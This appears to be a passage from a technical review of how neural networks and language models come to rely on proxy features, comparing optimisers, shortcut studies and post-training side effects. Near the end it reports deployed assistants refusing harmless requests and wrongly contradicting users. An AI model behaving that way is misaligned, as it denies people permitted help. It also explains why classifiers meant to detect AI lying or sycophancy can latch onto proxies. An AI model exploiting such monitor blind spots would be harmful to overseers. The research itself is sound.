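In all these accounts, a proxy can gain an advantage early in training, and in most of them that advantage slows the learning of the target. The accounts differ on which property gives the proxy its advantage and on whether the advantage lasts.

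| Account | What gives the proxy its advantage | What happens with longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient starvation | Greater strength | The weaker feature's response stays reduced |
| Kernel of a linear network on clustered data | Matching the label in most examples | Reliance falls to a level set by the noise |
| XOR with very rare exceptions | Being linear when the target is not | Not covered by the theorem |
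| XOR or parity with a constant share of exceptions | Being simpler than the target | The target overtakes the proxy |
| Evolutionary game | An early lead, kept by full-batch updates | The target wins with mini-batches |

The predictions differ most sharply for training without random batches. In the single-neuron model of XOR, every update uses the average over all possible data, and the target still overtakes the proxy as long as exceptions make up a constant share of the data. The game predicts that the proxy keeps its lead under nearly the same conditions. By the XOR theorem, mini-batch training can still produce a network that follows the proxy, although the batches are large and the training time is limited.

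It would help to decide between them to train the same network on the XOR data with several batch sizes, continue well past the predicted overtaking time, and track accuracy on the exceptions. If the full-batch networks also learned to classify the exceptions correctly, random batches would not be necessary for the target to overtake the proxy.

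## Does the choice of optimiser change which feature wins?

An optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights. In the linear theory, replacing gradient descent with a sign-based method lowered the crossover value for the two-point data from 9 to 3. The choice of optimiser can also determine which of two features a nonlinear network relies on, but which optimiser produces the least reliance on the proxy depends on the dataset.

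### From gradient to update

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient *g* from a small batch of examples and moves each weight in proportion to it. Most versions add momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients that smooths out the differences between batches:

*v* ← 0.9*v* + *g*, step = −*ηv*

Here *η* is the learning rate. If one weight has three times the gradient of another, it moves three times as far.

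Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* for its gradient and *q* for the square of its gradient, and divides one by the root of the other:

step = −*ηm*/(√*q* + *ε*)

Here *ε* is Adam's small stability constant. Adam moves a weight whose gradient is steadily 3 as far as one whose gradient is steadily 1. Without its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, Adam uses only the sign of each gradient.

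Muon is a newer optimiser, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. It treats each weight matrix as a whole. We can write any gradient matrix as a sum of patterns, each linking a combination of the layer's inputs to a combination of its outputs, with a strength called a singular value. As Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath explain in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), Muon adds momentum and then sets every nonzero strength to about 1. According to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), this stops a few strong patterns from dominating the update and gives weaker ones relatively more influence.

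Adam evens out progress across individual weights, so its effect depends on the choice of coordinates. Muon instead evens out progress across patterns in the gradient, which stay the same if we rotate the inputs. A linear model with a single output has a weight matrix with one row, so its gradient contains only one pattern and Muon has nothing to even out. On the two-point data, Muon's steps therefore point along (1, 3), as gradient descent's do.

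The difference in speed is clearest in a two-layer linear network that starts from very small weights. Gradient descent learns a pattern of strength *s* in time proportional to 1/*s*. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) shows that spectral gradient descent, an idealised Muon without momentum, learns all the patterns at an equal rate. The learned strength of each pattern grows with the square of the training time until it reaches *s*, which takes time proportional to √*s*. If two patterns have strengths of 9 and 1, gradient descent takes nine times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one. Spectral gradient descent finishes the weaker pattern first, when the stronger one is a ninth complete.

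### When Adam uses a second feature

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer ReLU networks on data with three round clusters. In one setting, the negative class is centred at (−0.375, 0) and the positive class is split between clusters centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). A single cut on the first coordinate, *x*₁, separates the classes. The second coordinate, *x*₂, is near zero for the negative class and far from zero in either direction for the positive class, so separating the classes on *x*₂ takes two cuts, much like a slab.

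They proved that with gradient descent, every neuron ends up pointing along the first coordinate, so the network's output doesn't depend on the second, *x*₂. With sign-based updates, the neurons that push the output towards the positive class settle at 45° to the axes. For these neurons, the gradient along *x*₂ is small but never zero, and taking its sign turns it into a full-sized step. For the neurons that push the output towards the negative class, the sign of the gradient along *x*₂ alternates from step to step, so the steps in that direction cancel out.

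| Rule | Answers "positive" when |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | *x*₁ > 0 |
| Sign-based updates | 3*x*₁ + \|*x*₂\| > 0 |
| Best possible, for very tight clusters | 2*x*₁ + \|*x*₂\| > 0 |

The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that falls linearly with *ys*. Vasudeva and colleagues also analysed Adam with long running averages, but only for clusters with no spread. In that case, twice as many neurons use the second coordinate with Adam as with gradient descent. In experiments with a standard loss and finite samples, Adam again learned the bent boundary, but its test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher.

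Both coordinates in these data help to predict the label in both training and the test, so neither is a proxy. The theorem therefore shows that sign-based updates make a network use more features, but not that those features are better. If the second coordinate stopped predicting the label after training, the network trained with sign-based updates would start making mistakes, while the one trained with gradient descent would be unaffected.

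### The coloured patch

To test reliance on a proxy, Vasudeva and colleagues added a 2 × 2 coloured patch to the corner of images of handwritten digits. In training, every 0 had a red patch, and every 1 or 2 had a green patch. They trained a two-layer network with each optimiser until the loss reached 0.005, then swapped the colours in the test images. They also trained a linear model and measured how often each network agreed with it on those images.

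| Optimiser | Accuracy with colours swapped | Agreement with the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

A network that followed only the patch would score 0%, so neither network did that. But the SGD score is hard to interpret. If the three digits are equally common, a network that always answered "one or two" would score about 67%. Accuracy for each class would show whether the SGD network was recognising digits or mostly giving the same answer.

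The linear model's accuracy was at most about 71%, because the SGD network differed from it on 4.5% of the images, and at least about 70%, because the Adam network scored 86% and differed from it on 16%. The Adam network must therefore have been right on nearly every image where it disagreed with the linear model, which helps to explain Adam's advantage. The table gives one result per optimiser and does not show the variation between seeds.

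A harder test used images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The label was the class of the photograph, and the digit agreed with it in 95% of training images rather than all of them. A ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%. Adam had made the photograph's class easier to recover, but before the refit the network still followed the digit on most of the conflicting images.

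The gains on standard benchmarks were uneven:

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, SGD | Worst-group accuracy, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 43.7% | 69.6% |

On images, the difference between the optimisers is smaller than the variation between runs, and the researchers tried four combinations of settings for Adam but only one for SGD. The differences on text are large, but on CivilComments Adam also raised average accuracy by almost 11 points, so SGD may simply have trained the language model badly. MultiNLI gives better evidence, because average accuracy rose by less than 2 points.

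### A brighter pixel reverses the ranking

Dragutinović and colleagues found cases where networks trained with SGD relied less on the proxy than those trained with Adam or Muon. They trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, each with one extra lit pixel whose location depended on the class, so the digit and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel and on conflict probes, where each digit had the pixel of another class.

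At the default brightness, the SGD network mostly followed the digit on the conflict probes, and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. SGD also reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD's peak accuracy fell below Muon's. It also fell below Muon's when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel.

SGD tends to learn the dominant feature first, which is the digit (the target) when the pixel is dim and the pixel (the proxy) when it is bright. Muon learns both features at once, so the weaker one has more influence than it has under SGD. This hurts when the pixel is dim, because the weaker feature is then the proxy, and helps when the pixel is bright.

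When the two patterns have strengths of 9 and 1, gradient descent has learned only the stronger one midway through training, while spectral gradient descent has learned both equally. At that point, the model trained with gradient descent relies entirely on the stronger pattern, whether that is the target or the proxy, and the model trained with spectral gradient descent relies half on each.

This explanation also fits the coloured patch, which covers four pixels and is probably a stronger cue than one dim pixel. Brightening a pixel is a form of the amplification that Hermann and colleagues used, and in both cases amplifying the feature made it more influential.

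The linear theory is only an analogy for these networks because, as with gradient starvation, a perfect target and a perfect proxy don't form two separate patterns in the data. In the linear theory, both optimisers also eventually learn every pattern, so the difference between them would be temporary. But in a run of 100 passes through the data, SGD's preference for the digit levelled off and showed no sign of disappearing.

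The peak accuracies show each optimiser's best point during training, which can only be found with test images that lack the proxy. A developer who had such images could also use them to detect the proxy. The conflict probes are more informative about the finished networks. Activation probes on the last hidden layer recovered both digit and pixel perfectly whichever optimiser was used, so all the networks represented both features, and the optimisers differed in how much each feature influenced the answer.

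In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the SGD model could also count in steps of −2, but the Muon and Adam models could not. The researchers suggest that learning everything at once encourages a network to store each step size separately, even though one shared rule would cover them all. But SGD's advantage disappeared when they switched to the usual classification loss, added a standard normalisation layer, or added the fully connected layers that most transformers have.

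### Targets with and without an easy first step

Some complex targets can be learned in stages, which may favour some optimisers over others. Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on a staircase target that depended on eight inputs, with a single input as a proxy that agreed with the target in 90% of examples. Test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. The Adam network learned the proxy early and then largely forgot it. With their software's default starting weights, the gap was much smaller, with SGD at 95.6% and Adam at 97.3%.

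Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, point out that a staircase has a low-order entry point, meaning that a few of its inputs, or even one, already help to predict the label. Take the smallest case, with inputs of +1 or −1:

label = +1 if *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ ≥ 0, otherwise −1

Here *x*₁ alone gives the right label for three of the four possible input combinations, so a network can learn *x*₁ first and add *x*₂ later. In a strict parity, such as *x*₁*x*₂, each input alone gives the right label only half the time. With ten inputs, even knowing nine of them doesn't help predict the label.

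Zhang and Liu trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on strict parities of 1 to 20 signs. The networks received a noisy reading of each sign, and there was no proxy. They compared SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon. All three did well up to eight signs, but their performance differed beyond that.

| Signs in the parity | SGD | Adam | Muon | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
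| 9 | 92.0% | 89.5% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 99.8% |
| 11 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 52.3% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 52.9% | 51.9% | 49.9% | 99.5% |

With 13 or more signs, all three optimisers were at chance, although the readings still contained enough information for at least 90% accuracy. SGD beat Adam at nine to eleven signs with each of the three seeds. Muon's results are less certain. For every parity from seven to twelve signs, it did best at the lowest learning rate tried, so a lower rate might have improved its results. Widening the search for SGD at ten signs raised its validation accuracy by about 4 points.

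Adam's advantage on the staircase therefore doesn't extend to every complex target, and it may depend on the easy first step. The two experiments also differ in depth, noise and the presence of a proxy. Training networks with each of the three optimisers on a strict parity that competes with a simple proxy would distinguish between these explanations.

### The same optimiser on two tasks

Zhang and Liu also measured reliance on a proxy in two larger tasks. In the first, the label was the majority vote of 17 independent signs, and a stronger cue agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. In the second, the label was the product of two signs, with the relevant pair varying between examples, and the cue agreed with the label in 65% of the training examples. In the test for both tasks, the cue agreed with the label half the time.

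| Accuracy where cue and label conflict | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 35.7% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Product of two signs | 81.7% | 72.3% | 83.4% |

Models trained with Muon relied on the cue most in the first task, where reversing it changed 74% of their answers, compared with 58% for Adam. In the second task, reversing the cue changed only 7% of their answers, the fewest of the three optimisers. The cue was also much less predictive in the second task, so we can't attribute this change to the type of target alone.

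The majority-vote result is hard to reconcile with the explanation of the pixel experiment. The cue was stronger than any single vote, so an optimiser that learns everything evenly should have relied on it less than SGD did. When Zhang and Liu removed the cue during training, all three optimisers reached about 80%, so the networks could learn the votes, and the cue caused Muon's low score.

An optimiser's advantage can also depend on inputs that have nothing to do with either feature. In the second task, one of the three pairs determined the label in only 10% of examples. On these rare examples, Muon scored 67.6%, while SGD and Adam scored about 56%. Zhang and Liu then retrained the networks, keeping the first-layer weights on 3,020 pure-noise inputs fixed at their starting values, so the noise still entered the network but those weights could not adapt to it. Accuracy rose to 84.4% for Muon,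 84.9% for SGD and 88.6% for Adam, which eliminated Muon's lead. Much of that lead seems to have come from how the optimisers fitted noise, rather than from Muon being better at learning rare rules.

### No optimiser favours the target as such

These experiments show that changing the optimiser can change which feature a model relies on, even when the data and architecture stay the same. No single optimiser led to the least reliance on the proxy in every experiment.

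| Experiment | Relied less on the proxy | Relied more |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch, Vasudeva and colleagues | Adam | SGD |
| Dim pixel, Dragutinović and colleagues | SGD | Adam, Muon |
| Bright pixel, Dragutinović and colleagues | Muon | SGD |
| Majority vote, Zhang and Liu | Adam, SGD | Muon |
| Product of two signs, Zhang and Liu | Muon, SGD | Adam |

Optimisers' update rules use only gradients, which contain no information about which feature people intended. An optimiser can favour strong features or spread its progress more evenly, and whether that helps the model learn the intended feature depends on the data. A developer who suspects a proxy can vary the optimiser along with other settings, but still needs conflict probes to choose between the resulting models.

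The networks were also small. Most had one or two hidden layers, and the largest were a ResNet-50 (roughly 25 million weights) and BERT-base (roughly 110 million). Muon's reliance on proxies was tested only in much smaller networks. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that SGD is too unstable for large language models, so the practical choice at that scale is between Adam and Muon, but most of the evidence here compares one of those two with SGD. On imbalanced data, *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* found Adam only slightly worse than Muon, and sometimes better.

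## Do language models follow proxies too?

Most of the networks in the experiments on optimisers started from random weights. A language model starts a labelled task after pretraining, in which it learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large amount of text. Pretraining can change which features are available to the model, meaning easy for it to extract, so a preference found in small networks trained from scratch may not carry over to language models.

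### Matching words instead of meanings

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that word overlap is a strong proxy for implication in MultiNLI, a standard training set for this task. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the premise implies the hypothesis in 2,158 training examples and does not in 261. About half of the 261 have a word such as "not" in the premise only, so a model could classify those correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

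The researchers built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which word overlap gives the right answer half the time. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the words are the same. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were nearly always right when overlap gave the right answer. When overlap gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

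BERT scored 0% on pairs with subject and object swapped, but other researchers had shown that it could do tasks that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the failure largely to the shortage of exceptions in MultiNLI. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem.

The 0% also depended on the random seed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the pretrained BERT model on MultiNLI's labelled examples. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Their accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, but their accuracy on the swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so even the best copy was only modestly better than guessing.

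Some copies relied almost entirely on overlap, while others made some use of syntax. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that these two groups lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Training a copy for longer would therefore probably not move it to the other group.

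### More pretraining, fewer exceptions needed

MultiNLI includes some examples that contradict the overlap proxy, and researchers can't control how difficult its sentences are. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, generated sentences for 20 tasks in which the proxy predicted the training labels perfectly. Each task paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence had its main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the", and every negative one had neither property. The test sentences had one property but not the other.

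They fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. Before comparing preferences, they checked that each model could learn each of the two features separately, and excluded the results if it couldn't. Most models passed, including many with little pretraining.

The researchers measured preference as the correlation between a model's answers and the linguistic feature on the conflicting sentences. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always follows the surface feature. If the model gives both answers equally often, a score of 0.5 means it follows the linguistic feature on 75% of the sentences.

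When the surface feature was a perfect proxy for the linguistic one, only the model pretrained on 30 billion words showed a consistent preference for the linguistic feature, and even it often followed the surface feature. The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences where the two features disagreed, labelled by the linguistic feature.

| Words of pretraining | Share of conflicting examples at which most models switch to the linguistic feature |
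|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partway through the switch at 0% |

In one task, where the proxy was whether the sentence was in title case, 10 conflicting examples in 10,000 were enough for the model with the most pretraining. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

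Pretraining therefore seems to keep influencing which features a model prefers well after the model can learn the linguistic ones. The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words is less controlled than the others, because the largest dataset also included news and web pages. Preferences also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without conflicting examples, but strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features.

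### Learning the rule from the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. A prompt has room for few examples, so several different rules often fit all of them.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave prompts with 16 labelled examples each to two versions of GPT-3. In one prompt, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so either sentiment or topic could explain the labels. They then tested the models on 1,200 texts where the two features implied different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Like Scimeca and colleagues, they measured each feature's accuracy as the share of test texts on which the model's answer matched that feature.

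With two labels and two features that always disagree, the accuracies for the two features add up to 100%. A score of 50% can mean the model mixes the features or uses neither, since a model that always gave the same label would also score 50%. The researchers adjusted the models' outputs to reduce any overall bias toward one label.

Both versions of GPT-3 relied much more on sentiment than on topic, length, punctuation or the presence of particular words. On pairs of sentences, the original version tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while the version further trained to follow instructions tended to follow the standard label, such as whether one sentence implies the other. That training may have included similar tasks, so the difference doesn't show that instruction training generally makes models rely more on meaning.

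The researchers also tried to steer the models towards either the standard feature or its rival. They used informative label words ("positive" instead of 1), an instruction naming the feature, an explanation after each example, or examples that only the intended feature could explain.

| Accuracy on the intended feature | Original GPT-3, standard feature | Instruction-trained, standard feature | Original GPT-3, rival feature | Instruction-trained, rival feature |
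|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Informative labels | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Conflicting examples | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

These are averages over tasks, and the columns for the standard feature exclude sentiment, which the models already preferred. Instructions hardly helped the original GPT-3 but did help the instruction-trained version. Conflicting examples were not always the most effective method, and no method worked reliably against a strong preference. The instruction-trained model kept classifying reviews by sentiment whether the researchers added conflicting examples or an instruction favouring punctuation.

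Whether examples are in the prompt or in the training data can also affect how a model generalises from them. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used the partial-exposure design, where the data include three of the four combinations of two features and only one feature predicts the label. Small transformers trained on these data classified the missing combination entirely by the predictive feature. Other transformers, trained to learn new categories from prompts, saw the same kind of data in the prompt and were equally likely to choose either label for the missing combination, as an exemplar-based learner would be.

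The input features in this experiment were random patterns of equal difficulty, so neither had an advantage. This may be why training on partial-exposure data gave a purely rule-based result here but not in Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment with film reviews.

Chan and colleagues gave language models prompts that paired words for shapes and colours with nonsense labels. Unlike the small transformers, a model with 70 billion weights generalised partly by rule from the prompt, while one with 1 billion weights was almost purely exemplar-based. Small transformers also became rule-based in context after training on prompts that required it. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns, and that only larger models learn to search for them.

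### Rating 37 features

A 2026 study compared a much wider range of text features and found that a single number per feature could usually predict which of two features a classifier would rely on. The researchers chose 37 features with two values each, from capital letters to whether a passage contains a false claim. They could build all four combinations of values for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. For language and code, for example, they trained a classifier to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. They repeated each experiment with the correlation reversed (English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 experiments.

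Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. Both classes covered the same topics. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned it to answer X or Y, and trained activation probes on the original model to make the same classification. They used the held-out combinations as conflict probes for both kinds of classifier.

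They measured preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one label divided by the probability of the other:

difference between *A* and *B* = average over the two held-out combinations of ln(probability of *A*'s label / probability of *B*'s label)

If the classifier gives Spanish prose a 99% chance of having the "Spanish" label, the log-odds favour language by 4.6. If it gives English code a 90% chance of having the "English" label, they favour language by 2.2. Averaging the two gives a difference of 3.4 between language and code. Unlike accuracy, this measure distinguishes a slight preference from a strong one.

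The researchers gave each feature a strength *s* and chose the strengths so that

difference between *A* and *B* ≈ *s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*)

This works much like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their match. To test the model, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuned model | Activation probe on averaged activations |
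|---|---|---|
| R² on pairs left out of the fit | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If *A* beats *B* and *B* beats *C*, how often *A* beats *C* | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits, as in "l33t") were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the model was fine-tuned to separate emotional passages containing lies from unemotional, truthful ones. Given an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, it chose the "unemotional" label with log-odds of 5.6, a probability of more than 99%.

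This matters for classifiers meant to detect bad behaviour in AI systems. Suppose developers train one on conversations where a model was sycophantic only towards users seeking validation. The classifier may learn to recognise those users and miss sycophancy towards anyone else. In Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, but only harmful advice improved by a lot.

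### Why the ratings work for activation probes

For an activation probe, a short calculation explains why one number per feature is enough. Suppose the target *t* and the proxy *p* are +1 or −1, and each adds its own vector to the model's average activation:

activation = baseline + *t***u** + *p***v**

In training *t* equals *p*, so the average activations of the two classes differ along **u** + **v**. A strongly regularised linear probe, one with a heavy penalty on large weights, points roughly in that direction. On a passage with *t* = 1 and *p* = −1, its score relative to the baseline is

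(**u** − **v**) · (**u** + **v**) = |**u**|² − |**v**|²

The probe therefore follows whichever feature changes the activations more, and each feature's strength is the squared length of its vector. If the proxy's vector is three times as long as the target's, the score is 1 − 9 = −8. The L2 solution for the two-point data, *t* + 9*p*, also gives −8 on this conflict probe.

In the study, the size of a feature's effect on the activations predicted its strength for activation probes. It predicted strength less well for fine-tuning, where a single inserted word or symbol could be much stronger than would be expected from its effect on the average activation. Feature strengths under the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.63, so a feature's strength also depends on the training method. Across four other language models, the rank correlation with the original strengths was at least 0.98 for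 activation probes and between 0.82 and 0.92 for fine-tuning.

### Naming the feature and reversing the correlation

In the language-and-code example, the developer may want a classifier for code even though language is the stronger feature. The researchers put a description of the intended feature in the prompt, which usually moved the fine-tuned model towards that feature, including in most cases where the model had relied more on the other one. In the 27-billion-weight model, this worked even when the intended feature was lying. The description barely changed the activation probe that averages over the passage, because it had little effect on how the model represented the passage itself.

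Making the losing feature more intense, for example by making every sentence a blatant lie, also had a large effect only under fine-tuning. It shifted the log-odds toward that feature by an average of 3.7 under fine-tuning, compared with 0.22 for activation probes. Under fine-tuning, this reversed 58% of near-ties but few decisive results.

Reversing the correlation between two features can change which one a model learns, so strength is not the only factor. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but when the researchers paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned confidence. Similar reversals occurred between sycophancy and parenthetical asides, and between sycophancy and hedging. Reversals were more common when the two features overlapped in the activations, but the researchers found no reliable explanation for them.

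Activation probes almost never showed such reversals, and the calculation above explains why. When the correlation is reversed, the probe points along **u** − **v** and the conflicting passages lie along **u** + **v**, so the score is still |**u**|² − |**v**|², even if **u** and **v** are not orthogonal.

The researchers also added counterexamples, which are passages from the held-out combinations, labeled according to the weaker feature. The number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. Warstadt and colleagues could not separate the two effects, because they varied the share in a training set of fixed size.

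Adding one whole missing combination, as in partial exposure, moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature. This corrected the remaining combination in 69% of cases, but usually failed when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7. Most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying. A few examples that contradict the proxy may therefore be enough for grammar but not for a much weaker feature.

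When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs used neither and gave almost every passage the same label. Retraining sometimes changed which feature the model relied on. A difference near zero is therefore not good evidence that a model relies on both features equally.

A person designed the experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems carried out most of the work. The researchers rate its rigour as slightly below an interim update from a research training programme. They did not review the code in detail and are most concerned about the process that generated the passages. They matched passage lengths in the test data but not in the training data. They are about 80% confident in the overall account but think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The general ranking has better support than the result of any single contest because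 it appeared across several models and training methods.

### Proxies in deployed models

Companies turn a pretrained model into an assistant by post-training it on many smaller datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that each dataset can also accidentally teach the model to link the form of a request to the behaviour. The target feature is whatever makes the behaviour appropriate, and the examples rarely define it completely.

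Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect and then giving 13 as the right answer. When the wording was varied, it wrongly said no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" all 20 times, but never said no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Both questions use the same arithmetic, so the wording must have caused the difference. Murray and colleagues could not find a simple rule that covered all the wordings they tried.

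SURF, an automated search, found failures like this. One language model writes prompts that combine features such as "asks for a yes or no answer" or "uses technical vocabulary", and another scores the tested model's replies for a chosen fault. The search then repeats, making more use of features from the prompts whose replies scored highest. For each model and fault, the table gives the percentage of the final 75 prompts that produced a clear failure.

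| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 12% | 52% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 91% | 39% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 39% | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 63% | 23% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 88% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
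| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 60% | 13% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 100% | 85% | 47% | 13% |

The search selects prompts that cause failures, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The researchers reworded each prompt 20 times and collected 100 replies to every version. Except for unneeded mathematics, the average failure rates were generally in the tens of per cent, so most of the faults did not depend on one exact wording. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe newer ones.

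Failures alone don't show that the training data caused them, and the companies have not released those data. Murray and colleagues therefore examined Tülu 3, a model whose post-training data are public. They searched for training replies similar to a faulty one and tallied the features that the prompts for those replies had in common.

The language model Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to formal language. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset. The model also learned to associate LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, with the software tool sympy. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX and 65% of the answers used sympy, which Tülu 3 couldn't run. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning increased its use of sympy by 50% and lowered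 its accuracy, because it often made up the tool's output.

The researchers tested causation with questions about inventions. In about 250 training examples, the prompt was a question about when someone invented something they had not invented, and the reply rejected the false claim in the question. The target feature was whether the claim was false, and the proxy was the form of the question. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims too, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

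When Murray and colleagues retrained the model with fewer false claims or with added examples of true ones, it rejected fewer true claims but still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The true claims worked as conflicting examples, like the sentences Warstadt and colleagues added to their training sets.

Later training did not reliably remove these associations. Some became stronger and others weaker, with no clear pattern, after training on comparisons between better and worse replies and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They also appeared in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, greatly reduced failure rates in Claude models but did not eliminate the failures.

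### Putting the rule into words

If developers know the intended rule but lack examples where it and the proxy give different answers, they can describe the rule in words. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a description to change the training loss. The aim is for the model to follow the rule even after the description is removed from its prompt.

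They tested the idea on AmbiMath, a set of 200 examples, each with two input numbers and one answer. For an answer *y*, the inputs are *x*₁ = *y* − 2 and *x*₂ = *y* + 2, so both "add 2 to *x*₁" and "subtract 2 from *x*₂" fit every example. With test inputs of 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. A written description specifies which input to use, but the model still has to learn the arithmetic from the examples.

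The method calculates the loss on each example three times: without a description (*L*₀), with the correct description (*L*₊), and with a misleading description that points to the other input (*L*₋). It then minimises

loss = *L*₀ + *λ*(*L*₊ − *γL*₋)

Here *λ* and *γ* set the influence of the descriptions. The minus sign in the last term trains the model not to produce the labelled answer when given the misleading description. This weakens the link between that description and the training labels. The term does not penalise a wrong answer, because the labelled answer on AmbiMath is correct under both rules.

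The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and tested it without any description in the prompt.

| Method | Accuracy when *x*₁ is intended | Accuracy when *x*₂ is intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Correct description in the training prompts | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| Both descriptions in one training prompt | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Three versions of each example, with all three losses minimised | 60.0% | 84.2% |
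| Three versions, with the misleading loss subtracted | 96.3% | 100.0% |

Under ordinary fine-tuning, the two accuracies sum to 100%, so the model applied one of the two rules to every test example but often chose the unintended one. Including the correct description in the training prompts did not reliably help when the description was absent at test time. On AmbiMath, the last two methods used the same descriptions and weights and differed only in the sign of the misleading loss, so subtracting that loss accounts for the improvement between them.

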